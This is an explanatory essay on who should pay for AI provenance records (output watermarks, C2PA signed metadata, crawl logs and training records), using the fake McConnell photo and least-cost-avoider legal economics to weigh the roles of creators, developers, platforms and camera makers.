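# Who Should Pay for AI Provenance Records: Creators, AI Developers or Platforms

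## What provenance records are and what overseers need from them

Provenance data describes where a digital item came from and how it has been changed. It can be attached to the item or kept in a separate record. In discussions of AI, output provenance shows whether an AI system made or altered a piece of content, and which system did. Training provenance shows what material an AI developer collected and what it then used to train a given model. Creating, keeping, reading and checking these records costs money, and the main candidates for the work are the creators of content, the developers of AI systems and the platforms that distribute what both make.

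### One fake photograph

On July 7, 2026, an account on X posted a picture that seemed to show US senator Mitch McConnell on life support. McConnell had gone into hospital in mid-June and had hardly appeared in public since. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, reported that an online tool had found SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, in the image, which pointed to OpenAI's image tools. The watermark survived screenshots and sharing across several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. OpenAI had adopted SynthID only that May. If someone had made the same picture with the same tools in April, fact-checkers would probably have had little more than some visual oddities to go on.

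Now suppose a photographer who has covered the Senate for years sees the fake. The face reminds her of her own photos, and she suspects that the developer trained its generator on the archive on her website. The watermark can't help her find out, because it links the image to one company's tools but contains no information about the pictures used to build them.

The records needed to answer her question and the fact-checker's follow different routes. The output record begins on the developer's servers when the model produces the image and the developer's software adds the watermark and perhaps a signed note about the file's origin. When the user downloads the file and uploads it somewhere else, the note often disappears. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, explains that platforms commonly strip attached data from shared files. They may do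 this simply to protect users' privacy. A reader or fact-checker then uses a tool to check the picture for whatever remains of the record, and acts on the result. Anybody who has the picture can at least try to read the record.

The training record begins on the photographer's own website, with her pictures and any refusal she has posted beside them. A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, requests the pictures, and its operator stores copies. The operator discards some and mixes the rest with material from elsewhere, and a developer trains a model on the result. Months later, the photographer can't download anything that would show her what happened, because everything after the crawler's visit took place on other people's machines. Those people may not have kept proper records either. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a paper on proving how a model was trained,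 cites an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative that found licensing and attribution problems across widely used training collections, with ambiguous or missing metadata.

### The tools

Metadata is data about a file, such as when somebody took a photograph and with which camera. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, but signed metadata carries a digital signature that stops being valid if somebody later changes the file or the metadata. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes an open standard for signed metadata, and Content Credentials is the public name for provenance data in that format. A valid signature shows who signed and that the file has not changed since. NIST and Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, both stress that it does not show whether the signer told the truth.

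A watermark is a signal in the pixels or sound of the content itself, usually too faint for a person to notice but detectable with a matching tool. It can survive copying that destroys metadata, as it did in the McConnell case, though that case involved only one picture. California legislative staff warned in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) that common screenshot and compression tools remove watermarks fairly easily.

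A verification tool reads a mark placed earlier, while a classifier guesses from the content alone. California's statute blurred the two by requiring an "AI detection tool"; the amended text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, calls it a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is better, because such a tool can find only the marks it was built to find. In October, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a standalone Google checker that covers content from Google's AI and its industry partners' tools. If it finds nothing, another generator could still have made the content. Classifiers aren't limited to marked content, but they make other mistakes. The head of one detection company, ZeroGPT, told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and odd lighting can get real images flagged as AI. "News images from conflict zones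 can often contain several of these qualities," he said.

The remaining tools concern training. A website's robots.txt is a text file in which the owner asks crawlers not to fetch certain pages, but the file by itself does not block them. A crawl log is a developer's record of which addresses its crawler fetched, when, and under what stated permissions. A training record links a specific model to the data used to train it. The photographer would need both the log and the training record, because a developer can fetch her pictures without training on them, or train on copies that another company fetched.

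*TAIBOM* (2025), a proposal for signed inventories of AI systems, lists each dataset with a signature, a version, a licence, a timestamp and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. It contrasts these inventories with model cards, the descriptive pages that developers publish with their models, which have no signature or integrity check. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a design for recording training runs, also criticises model cards, because people write them by hand and nobody can guarantee that they are complete or accurate.

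A "do not train" tag belongs partly to both kinds of record. *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance from the NSA and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, notes that creators can add one to an image's Content Credentials. The tag records the creator's refusal but not whether anyone respected it.

### Who could carry the work

Creators are the photographers, writers, musicians and newsrooms whose material circulates online and ends up in training sets. They know what they made and what they agreed to. An AI developer is an organisation that builds a generative AI system; EU law calls it the provider. A platform is a service that distributes other people's content, such as a social network or a search engine. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) applies its platform duties to services with more than two million unique monthly users.

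Two more parties complicate this, and that statute covers them as well. Camera makers are one, because the facts about a photograph arise inside the device, before the creator handles the file. A photographer can sign her picture afterwards, but then viewers have only her word for how it was made. Young and colleagues concluded that an ordinary offline camera cannot support high-confidence provenance either, and that manufacturers would have to build protected hardware into it, which creators cannot do themselves.

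Model-hosting sites offer AI models for download. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with a suitable computer can run a copy, and a user with some skill may be able to remove the step that adds the mark. The developer no longer sees what the model produces, and the hosting site has the model but doesn't see how people use it. There is already disagreement about how far responsibility should extend to later uses of a model. While California's amendments were going through the legislature, TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the bill left developers to police the businesses that license their systems.

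### Five questions

An overseer may be a regulator, a court, a journalist or the photographer herself. To hold an AI developer to account, an overseer must be able to answer five questions. For each one, it matters who has the relevant facts when those facts first arise.

1. Did an AI system make or alter this item, and which one? Whoever runs the generator has the facts at the moment of generation. For an online service that is usually the developer; for a downloaded model it is the person running the copy.
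2. Is this recording what a device captured? The facts arise in the camera or phone, in hardware and software that its maker designed, and the person holding it saw the scene.
3. Did a developer collect this page, when, and against what stated refusal? The crawler's operator has the record of the visit. The website's owner knows what refusal she had posted that day, if she kept the old versions, and her server may have logged the visit too.
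4. What did the developer train this model on? Only the developer has the full answer, along with anyone who later trained the model further. Where it bought or downloaded a ready-made collection, the origins of individual items may be known only to the collector.
5. Can an outsider check the answer without trusting the party that kept the record? Nobody holds this one by default. The record-keeper has to provide for it while events are happening, for instance by lodging a fingerprint of the data with somebody independent.

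Rules on marking AI content have to distinguish altering content from touching it up. California treats cropping, resizing, sharpening, changes of colour or file format and a few similar edits as minor modifications, which do not trigger the duty to mark. The mark must convey the developer's name, the system and its version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Even a complete mark can mislead. The Assembly committee's staff described feeding a genuine photograph through a generator that adds a watermark but changes nothing else, so that the watermark becomes evidence that the photograph is fake.

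The absence of an AI mark also does not establish that a camera took the picture. Five days after the fake, McConnell's office released a photograph of him with his wife in a rehabilitation facility, and posts on X claimed that it was AI-generated or dated from 2023. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, found no earlier appearance of it online, and several forensic experts found no evidence of AI generation. PolitiFact also had to explain the cropping on the senator's website, which cut off most of a newspaper in the shot. These checks found nothing wrong, but a trustworthy, dated record from the camera would have answered both rumours directly.

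The bodies promoting provenance records disagree about whether people should distrust pictures that lack one. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, hopes that missing credentials will in time be enough to signal that content might not be trustworthy. The NSA and its partners hold that a missing record should not automatically count against a picture, since people leave records out for privacy and technical reasons. For now the agencies' position is stronger, because only some cameras and phones can sign pictures, and distrusting unsigned ones would hurt eyewitnesses and freelancers most.

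Independent checking is the hardest of the five, as watermarks show. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, though the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool. Schenk (2026), in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, saw the detector in Google's chatbot report a watermark in a video and later appear to contradict that result for the same file. Five disputed images are too few to give an error rate, and the posters had their own reasons to deny using AI. But no outsider could settle the matter, because the detector belongs to Google and everyone else has to trust its results. IPTC explains that watermarking systems that resist deliberate removal stay proprietary because anyone who knows the algorithm can easily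 reverse-engineer it.

Outsiders can check even less about a model's training data. Cryptographers can already prove that a particular output came from a particular model without revealing the model, but *ZKPROV* (2025) observes that such proofs don't show which dataset the model was trained on. It proposes a proof that a developer trained a model on a specific, authenticated dataset, with the contents kept confidential. *AIBoMGen* takes a more practical approach, placing a neutral platform between the developer and the training run to record the input files, settings, computing environment and resulting model during training. Both are research designs that can tie a model to a set of files, but someone still has to vouch for where the files came from and whether, for example, a photographer had refused to let them be used.

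### Acting, paying first and paying in the end

People arguing about who should pay often fail to distinguish who must do the work, who pays for it first, and who bears the cost once prices have adjusted, though these can be three different parties. California requires developers to offer a verification tool at no cost to the user, and lets them meet this duty by directing users to someone else's tool. An outside company may therefore do the work and bill the developer. The no-cost rule covers only the use of the tool, so if the developer then raises its subscription price, its customers bear part of the cost, including any fact-checker who subscribes.

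Economists have a standard result for the last of the three. In a competitive market, when a small cost lands on each unit sold, the share that buyers end up bearing is

E<sub>s</sub> / (E<sub>s</sub> + E<sub>d</sub>)

where E<sub>s</sub> is the percentage by which sellers change the quantity they offer when the price moves by one percent, and E<sub>d</sub> is the corresponding figure for buyers, taken as a positive number. Suppose, purely for illustration, that protected signing hardware adds $8 to the cost of a camera, with E<sub>s</sub> at 3 and E<sub>d</sub> at 1. Buyers bear three quarters of it, so the price rises by $6 and the makers absorb $2. The split would be the same if the law sent the bill to the buyers. A few large companies dominate cameras, so real figures would differ, but the general lesson carries over: the side that can more easily walk away pays less.

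IPTC estimates that the certificate a publisher needs to sign its identity costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and expects most of the expense to come from fitting signing into the newsroom's workflow. A large agency can spread these costs over thousands of pictures, but a freelance photographer whose clients set her rates would have to do the work and pay for it herself, without being able to pass the cost on.

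Who pays first matters even if the costs would eventually be divided the same way, because a freelancer who can't afford the upfront cost won't sign her work, and no record will be created. A client or a public fund could pay for her certificate while she still does the signing. Economists of law would assign the work to whoever can do it most cheaply, but that principle gives little guidance on who should pay for it. Developers could also pay for records they don't control, for example by paying an independent observer to log their training runs and keep the log.

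## How to find the least-cost avoider in a chain of record-keepers

The least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Legal economists would require that party to prevent the harm or make it pay when the harm occurs. The idea grew out of an older argument about whether it matters which party the law chooses.

### When the choice would not matter

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) imagined a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a neighbour's farm. Two steers destroy three tons of crops a year and three destroy six. Crops sell at $1 a ton, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, he pays that $3. If the law leaves the loss with the farmer, the farmer will offer up to $3 to be rid of the steer, and a cattle-raiser who keeps it gives up that money. Either way, the third steer costs him $3 on top of its feed and care,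 so the herd ends up the same size and the law affects only which of the two men is richer.

This holds if bargaining costs nothing, an assumption Coase called very unrealistic. According to *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020), Coase did not consider the result his article's central insight and used costless bargaining as a convenient fiction to expose a mistake in earlier theory. His later list of what a real bargain takes is more useful for record-keeping. Someone has to find the other party, explain what is on offer, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When all this costs more than the bargain would gain, nobody makes the bargain, and the cost stays with whoever the law first assigned it to.

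A photographer who suspects that a developer trained on her archive would get stuck on the first item, because she doesn't know whose crawlers visited her site. The developer would have to trace the owners of an enormous number of pages to ask their permission. Even if the two found each other and agreed that her pictures were off limits, she would need the crawl log and the training record to inspect the developer's compliance, and she would need the same records to police an agreement about keeping them.

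Negotiation is difficult for a different reason when many parties would benefit. In an invented example, a platform could keep provenance data attached to uploaded files for $40,000 a year, which would save each of 400 newsrooms $500 a year in checking. The total saving would be $200,000 a year, five times the cost. But the platform can't easily keep the data on files only for newsrooms that pay, so each newsroom does best by letting the others pay. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, count the cost of excluding such freeloaders among the costs of negotiating.

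Bargaining does work in parts of the chain. Medema (2014) reports in *Juris Prudence*, a study of how the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi read Coase, that Calabresi thought markets could handle harms where the parties already had a contract they could adjust. A developer and a business that licenses its model have such a contract. If the law makes one of them responsible for marking, they can shift the work or the price in the next licence, so the choice between them matters less than the lobbying over it suggests. Coase also pointed out that a single firm replaces bargains with management decisions. Google, for example, runs both image generators and YouTube, so it can carry a mark from one to the other without another firm's agreement. Creators have no such contract with a crawler's operator and are not part of the same firm.

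### Calabresi's test, in steps

Calabresi knew the claim that it doesn't matter who bears a cost before he read Coase, because economists already applied it to wages and workplace injuries. He objected that it assumed an "all knowing, all rational economic world which does not exist". In one of his examples, making pedestrians bear the cost of car accidents doesn't raise the price of cars, so it doesn't discourage anyone from buying one. Similarly, leaving photographers to bear the cost of missing training records adds nothing to the price of an AI subscription.

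In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Calabresi took it as axiomatic that accident law should mainly reduce the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them, a line that *Risk, Courts, and Agencies* quotes. Courts already had a way of doing this, the Learned Hand test, named after an American judge. The judge or jury has to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm multiplied by its probability, and the defendant is negligent if the precaution would have cost less.

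In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) proposed that the court decide only which party was in the better position to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of preventing it, and to act on that comparison. That party would then bear the loss, whether or not it had behaved reasonably. Under Calabresi's earlier definition, if the cost fell on somebody at random, the least-cost avoider would be the party that person would find it most worthwhile to bribe to prevent the harm. The newsrooms in the example above would bribe the platform, because they would get nothing for bribing the photographer.

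For someone assigning record-keeping duties, the test comes down to six steps.

1. **List the precautions** that would answer one specific question. If the question is whether an AI system made a picture, somebody can mark the picture at generation, keep the mark through upload, read it, and show viewers the result.
2. **Price each one per item it covers.** Calabresi and Hirschoff note that a $100 safety device which prevents ten equal accidents costs $10 for each. Suppose a signing certificate costs $600 a year. A freelancer who publishes 300 pictures pays $2 for each, and an agency with 60,000 pays one cent.
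3. **Find who has the facts when they arise.** Reconstructing a crawl log years later may cost far more than keeping it, or be impossible.
4. **Find who can act on the facts.** A clear warning on a cosmetic may make the buyer the best judge of the risk, because she can pick another product. Calabresi and Hirschoff doubt that the same warning on the only drug that will save her life does so. A notice that a developer may collect public pages leaves a photographer who needs a public portfolio in much the same position as the patient.
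5. **Ask who would respond to a duty.** An anonymous user who runs a downloaded model and removes its marking step may be able to comply for nothing, but a regulator is unlikely ever to find him.
6. **Add the cost of enforcement.** Checking a few dozen large companies costs less than checking millions of creators, though a cheap check on the wrong party achieves little.

The steps may point to different parties. Calabresi and Hirschoff recognised that the party best able to judge a risk isn't always best placed to act on it, and that a court must then weigh one advantage against the other. Where doubt remains, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on the party that can most cheaply correct a mistake by paying the true cheapest avoider to act. In disputes between creators and large companies, this favours putting the duty on the company. A developer that wrongly bears the duty to read refusals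 can pay web hosts to supply them in a standard form, but photographers can't pool their money to buy a log from a developer.

### A chain of three stages

Pricing a precaution per item is harder when its value depends on what others do afterwards. Take a purely illustrative case with three stages. AI developers mark 90% of the items their systems generate, 50% of the marks survive upload to a platform, and somebody reads 60% of the marks that survive. The share of AI items that end up identified is

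I = m × s × r = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27

where m is the share marked, s the share of marks that survive and r the share of surviving marks that somebody reads. The chain misses nearly three quarters of the items, even though the first stage works nine times out of ten.

| Change | Marked | Survive | Read | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 50% | 60% | 27% |
| Perfect marking | 100% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
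| Perfect reading | 90% | 50% | 100% | 45% |
| Better survival | 90% | 90% | 60% | 48.6% |
| Better survival and better reading | 90% | 90% | 90% | 72.9% |

Perfect marking adds three points to identification, and raising survival to 90% adds 21.6. Because the first change is ten points wide and the second is forty, comparing single points is fairer. From the starting position, one more point of marking adds 0.30 points of identification (s × r), one of survival adds 0.54 (m × r), and one of reading adds 0.45 (m × s). The next unit of money should go into survival unless a point of survival costs more than 1.8 times as much as a point of marking, or more than 1.2 times as much as a point of reading. If points cost the same at every stage, the money should always go to the weakest one.

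The best use of money changes as earlier spending takes effect. Once survival reaches 90%, another point of marking or survival adds 0.54 points, while another point of reading adds 0.81. A regulator who had correctly put all the early effort into platforms' upload software would then do better to pay for verification tools and train people to use them. A split of effort fixed by statute is therefore likely to be wrong within a few years, even if it was right when enacted.

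This arithmetic does not depend on who suffers when identification fails. Senator McConnell and his family had a great deal at stake in the fake hospital picture but controlled none of the three stages. A developer embarrassed by unlabelled fakes controls the marking, where perfection would add three points. The platform controls the stage with the most room for improvement but may have little reason of its own to improve it. The test therefore often selects a party that would not have volunteered, and that party must be given a reason to act, through a legal duty or a payment.

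The calculation treats the stages as unrelated, but the people most eager to deceive are also the most likely to strip marks. If a tenth of uploads come from deliberate fakers, a survival rate of 90% could mean that every honest mark survives and every faker's mark is gone. The calculation also counts only marks that somebody finds and ignores false ones, such as the AI watermark added to a genuine photograph when someone runs it through a generator. A higher survival rate preserves those false marks too.

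### Where a single bearer fails

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, distinguish two kinds of precaution. In joint care, more effort by one party makes the other's effort more productive, while in alternative care it makes the other's effort less productive. They reserve the term "least-cost avoidance" for the extreme case of alternative care, where one party's precaution is enough and the other's is wasted. For example, if a swimmer and a diver can each prevent a collision, only the one who can do so at lower cost should take precautions.

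The three stages are joint care, meaning that the value of each depends on the others. Better survival raised the value of an extra point of marking from 0.30 to 0.54, and if survival fell to zero, marking would be worth nothing. If a court charged developers alone for every unidentified AI picture, under the starting figures they would still be paying for 70% of pictures after marking all of them perfectly. They could do nothing more in their own systems to reduce the bill, although a few might pay platforms to improve theirs. It is sensible to look for the party that can prevent failures most cheaply at each stage and hold it responsible for that stage.

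Gaps matter even more in training provenance, because the photographer needs both the crawl log and the training record. Spending more on the better-kept record won't help her.

Some precautions within a stage substitute for one another. For example, signed metadata and a watermark can both record a picture's origin. If, for illustration, metadata survives 20% of uploads and a watermark survives 50%, and the losses are unrelated, at least one survives 60% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.5). Adding metadata to the watermark therefore raises the survival rate by only ten percentage points, and by less where both fail for the same reason, such as heavy editing.

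### When nobody knows who is cheapest

In cases of alternative care, where either of two parties could prevent a harm alone, making the least-cost avoider pay can lead to too little prevention. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show this with a formal model in which two strangers can each prevent the same harm, and each knows her own cost of prevention but not the other's. If the harm happens, a court learns both costs and charges the whole loss to whoever could have prevented it at lower cost.

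Let the harm h be $100 and each party's cost be equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. A party who does nothing pays only if two things happen: the other party also does nothing, and the other party turns out to have had the higher cost. Both parties therefore take care only when their cost is below some cut-off c, which satisfies

c = (1 − c/h)² × h

The solution is c = h(3 − √5)/2, or about $38. If neither party knows the other's cost, a cut-off of $50 for each would give the lowest total cost. Neither takes care in 38% of cases under the court's rule, compared with 25% under the $50 cut-off. The paper calls the result under the court's rule a "tragedy of common safety" because neither party is paid for the protection from liability that her care gives the other.

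Fines avoid the problem because one party's bill no longer depends on what the other does. If a regulator fines anyone $50 for failing to take care, whether or not harm follows, each party takes care whenever that costs less than $50. The regulator doesn't have to measure anybody's costs, but it needs a fair idea of the range they fall in. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa acknowledge that they describe an ideal regulator and leave aside the danger that industry captures it.

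In this example, the expected total cost of prevention and harm is about $53 under the court's rule and $50 with fines, so the waste is modest. If the law names one of the two parties in advance to bear every loss, she always takes care, at an average cost of $50, and no harm occurs, so the total is the same as with fines. If her costs run only from $0 to $50, the average falls to $25, and naming her is better than both alternatives. Where one party's costs are reliably lower, a statute should therefore name that party, so that no one has to guess who will bear the loss.

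A crawler's visit to a website fits this model reasonably well. The site's server and the crawler's operator can each log the visit, and either log would be some evidence that it happened. If neither side knows what the other keeps, both may decide that storage isn't worth the money. The operator is clearly the cheaper record-keeper, because it already has software that records what it fetches and can spread the cost over an enormous number of pages, while a photographer may rent space on a server whose host deletes her logs. But the operator could leave entries out, which makes its log weaker evidence against it, so a site owner who can keep her own log cheaply still should.

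### When the cheapest party gains from failure

Being able to prevent harm at low cost doesn't give a company a motive to do it. Spier and Van Loo (2025) make this point about platforms, arguing that economics no longer justifies a broad shield from liability once an analysis includes the money platforms can make by allowing bad actors and the feasibility of automated monitoring. They write about harm caused by platform users, but their reasoning also applies to provenance wherever a platform earns money from content that a visible label would make less attractive.

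The conflict is greater for training records, because the record may be evidence against whoever keeps it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a complete training record costs $200,000 to keep, and that the developer's lawyers expect it to show that the developer owes rights holders $5 million. The developer faces a cost of $5.2 million and will resist. The cost to society is still about $200,000, since the other $5 million is a transfer from the developer to rights holders. An official who relied on the developer's estimate of the cost would wrongly conclude that record-keeping was an expensive precaution.

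Developers can fairly object to part of this, since court costs use up real resources and a published training record could reveal methods that took years to develop. These are good reasons to limit who may see a record, but not to stop keeping one. The party that can keep the records most cheaply should still do so, but someone else should control the evidence. For instance, an independent body could hold a fingerprint of each log from the day the developer writes it. The developer then couldn't rewrite the log undetected, though it could still leave things out at the start.

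### What carries over from accident law to AI records

Legal scholars who apply the test to AI have mostly considered accidents, and they disagree about which party it selects. Sharkey's *Products Liability in the Digital Age* (2022) applied it earlier to online platforms that sell other companies' goods. According to a review of her work on AI in the online law journal Jotwell, she finds the test well suited to systems whose workings nobody can follow, because a court can look for the party able to reduce the cost of accidents without reconstructing each of the system's decisions.

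That advantage applies to output marks, because a regulator doesn't need to understand the model to see that an image generator adds no mark. But it doesn't help the photographer, who wants to know whether her pictures went into a model and can't find out what happened inside the developer's systems. A theory that saves courts the trouble of finding out doesn't give her that information.

Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, sets three conditions for making AI companies pay for injuries regardless of fault. The company must be the least-cost avoider among those the law can deter. Consumers must be hard to deter, partly because their health insurers don't charge more to people who use risky AI products. The remaining risk must affect people individually, so that the company can insure against it and include the cost in its price. Logue finds that all three hold for physical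 injuries, such as those from self-driving cars, but not for financial advice. A market fall hits everyone at once, so liability would make the adviser the insurer of events beyond its control.

The deterrence condition applies here too, and it is the reason for the fifth step in the list above. The insurance condition does not, because a developer that decides not to log its crawls deprives every site owner of evidence on the same day, and insurance can't sensibly spread a loss that is both deliberate and shared by everyone at once. Compensation is also a poor substitute for a record, because the missing record would have shown who deserved payment. A duty to keep the record is the stronger remedy. Logue's worry about financial advisers, who don't control markets, has little force here because developers decide what they log.

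Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, would replace the cheapest-cost-avoider test. The doctor, driver or loan officer nearest the injury often looks like the cheapest avoider but has no real control over the system behind it. Segal would put liability on the "Best Algorithmic Risk Governor", the party best placed to observe, evaluate and govern risk across the whole system. Signs that a party fits this role include control over training data, model architecture and monitoring, and a view of risk across all users.

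For training provenance, these markers identify the developer almost by definition. The new label adds little here, since Calabresi and Hirschoff already looked for the party best able to judge and act, and Segal builds on their work. The proposal is a useful warning against stopping at the most visible person, who is often the creator who left out a tag or the user who posted an unlabelled picture. It fits output provenance less well, because a developer cannot see what a platform's upload software does to the developer's marks, and it controls the model but not other companies' servers.

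The argument against putting liability on developers is strongest where the harm depends on what a particular user does. Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this argument in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, published in The Regulatory Review. He was responding to a US Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable when users' activities broke securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable preventive steps. He argues that a broker with a compliance team is far better placed to prevent violations than the maker of a general-purpose model. He thinks even an individual user could probably get legal advice on one known activity for less than a provider would spend guarding against every possible violation. He grants that having a single obvious defendant saves administrative costs, but asks, as the legal scholar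 Richard Epstein does, whether worse incentives outweigh the saving.

How far this applies to provenance depends on what the record has to contain. Whether a caption misleads or a satirical picture is fair depends on the use, which the person who publishes it knows more about than the developer. But the developer adds the same mark to every output without knowing the user's plans, so no compliance programme has to anticipate each possible misuse. Solowey also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's prediction that full liability for all outputs would probably bankrupt AI providers. That objection applies much more to open-ended damages than to a duty to record, because the cost of a mark or a log depends on the number of items and not on the damage somebody later does with them. Solowey's warning about deep pockets does apply to a duty to record, because a developer that can afford to pay may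 still be unable to prevent a platform from stripping marks.

A person hit by a car knows it, so accident law can wait for her to sue, but someone whose pictures went into a model without a record may never find out, and if she suspects it, she lacks the proof. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) describes how many tort scholars favour strict liability for businesses that distribute opaque AI systems because negligence by such a system is hard to prove. He objects that the mainstream theory behind this step biases the analysis decisively in favour of strict liability. For provenance, the law can address missing proof more directly by requiring the records. Because victims may never discover the harm, penalties for a missing record can't wait until someone demonstrates an injury. This makes Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's argument for fines that apply whether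 or not harm occurs even stronger here than in their own examples.

The closest precedent concerns missing information about copyright. A filmmaker, for example, may want to use an old photograph with no owner's name on it. If she infringes, copyright law currently holds her liable however carefully she searched for the owner. *Copyright Accidents* (Bracha and Goold, 2016) treats such cases as accidents that both sides can help to prevent, and proposes excusing users who took all reasonable precautions. This negligence rule would still give users a reason to take care, and it would also give owners a reason to make their claims easy to find, because they would bear the loss from a careful user's mistake.

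Applied to crawling, their reasoning supports giving both sides a duty in proportion to what each can easily do. The site owner would post her refusal where a crawler can read it, and the crawler's operator would look for it, obey it and log what it found. The comparison with accidents fails for a developer that saw a refusal and collected the pictures anyway, because it acted deliberately. The reasoning also assumes that posting a refusal is easy for the owner, which depends on how many crawlers she must address and whether they all read the same wording.

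## Asking creators and camera makers to sign their work

Signing at the source helps the overseer tell whether a recording is what a device captured. The maker has to build signing into the camera, and the photographer has to own that camera, keep signing switched on and edit her pictures with software that preserves the record. Most companies that offer these tools use the C2PA standard.

### From the shutter to the signature

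Suppose the photographer who covers the Senate has a camera that supports C2PA. When she takes a picture, the camera creates a signed bundle of provenance data, which C2PA calls a manifest.

1. The camera writes assertions, which are statements about the picture. At least one must record whether a tool created the item or opened an existing one for editing, and C2PA's implementation guidance also requires a new picture's source type, such as a camera or a generative model. Other assertions can give the camera's model, the time and the place.
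2. It calculates a hash of the picture and puts that in the manifest, so that nobody can take the manifest off her picture and attach it to another.
3. It gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. Goedecke, in *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, explains that each camera has its own key, because otherwise anyone who extracted the key from one Sony camera could sign as any Sony camera.
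4. It attaches a certificate, which links the key to an authority that vouches for it. C2PA publishes a list of the certificates that validators should trust, and Goedecke counted only 26 on it in mid-2026.
5. A timestamping service adds a signed time, so that the signature can outlast the certificate. Pixel phones can do this without a connection, Google (2025) explains, because they keep a protected clock that the user can't reset.

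She then crops the picture in Photoshop, which keeps the camera's manifest and adds a second one, signed with its own key. The new manifest refers to the first, and if she combined two photographs, it would refer to the manifests of both. Anyone can follow these references back to the camera as long as every program along the way supports the standard.

A validator, C2PA's term for a verification tool, recalculates the file's hash and compares it with the recorded one. It also checks the signature against the certificate, traces the certificate to C2PA's list, and uses the timestamp to see whether the certificate was valid when the file was signed. In July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) listed results for 15 signed images from news sites. Thirteen passed. One image had changed after signing, which typically happens when a delivery network recompresses a file, and one certificate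 had expired.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Under the current rules, tools sign manifests, so the signature on the photographer's picture identifies the product that signed it, not the photographer. IPTC explains that a photographer or publisher who wants to be named must add an identity statement, signed with a second certificate. Viewers who find a news clip on another site can then use that statement to trace it to its publisher.

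The signature also doesn't show what was in front of the lens. Someone could photograph an AI image on a good monitor, and the camera would correctly sign the result as a camera capture. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* handles this by recording depth information with the picture, so a newsroom can distinguish a three-dimensional scene from a flat screen.

An attacker may also get a camera to sign a picture that it never took. Nikon released signing for its Z6 III on August 27, 2025, and on September 4 confirmed a security flaw that a photographer, Adam Horshack, had found. Nikon suspended the service and stopped issuing certificates, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

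Apple (2026) objects that C2PA attaches its data after capture and certifies edits from then on, so a failure anywhere in the editing chain can mislead viewers without their noticing. Apple's alternative, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro, signs the data from the sensor itself. Apple's servers develop that data into a reference image, which Apple describes as unalterable, and viewers can compare it with the edited photo. Apple competes with several companies behind C2PA, and only its newest phones have the feature. Still, signing only the capture avoids failures in the editing chain, though photo desks would have two systems to learn.

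### Prices, where anyone publishes them

Few prices have been published. *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (Nikon Rumors, September 2025) gave the Z6 III's price as $2,697, up from $2,499 before tariffs, but that is for the whole camera and doesn't show what the signing feature costs.

Canon (2026) began offering its system in May 2026 on two cameras, the EOS R1 and the EOS R5 Mark II, starting with news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Buyers must pay to activate signing, but the announcement doesn't give the price. Sony sells photojournalists and news organisations a licence that switches signing on, and also charges newsrooms for the website that runs its full set of checks. Its product page gives no price for either. For one professional video camera, Sony asks customers to contact its sales team.

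Sony supplies a free signing certificate but warns that it doesn't guarantee a valid C2PA signature. A photographer who needs strangers to accept her signature must get another certificate, one that traces back to a trusted list. IPTC's price estimate is for the separate certificate that names a publisher.

Companies that make cameras and editing tools have costs of their own. C2PA opened a conformance programme in June 2025, according to *Raising the bar for trust* by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-founded group that promotes the standard. A product must pass the programme to get a signing certificate from an authority on C2PA's list. The code for making manifests is free, but DigiCert (2026), which sells certificates, points out that a maker must still pass a technical and security evaluation and sign legal agreements. Nobody seems to have published what that costs a typical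 applicant.

Grove, in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, worries that the expense will shut out small teams building capture apps. Grove runs SSL.com, a certificate authority that now gives free basic one-year certificates to products that have passed. This saves small developers the price of a certificate but not the cost of passing, and freelance photographers can't use the offer. A tool that signs 60,000 pictures a year for an agency would also use up the free timestamps. Grove mentions up to 10,000 with each certificate, while SSL.com's product page, *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*, lists 2,500 a year.

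Early buyers of signing cameras also risk needing an update before current validators accept their work. The same product page says that since January 1, 2026, validators no longer have to accept signatures that depend on an interim list from the standard's first years. IPTC reports that Leica's and Nikon's cameras use older versions of C2PA.

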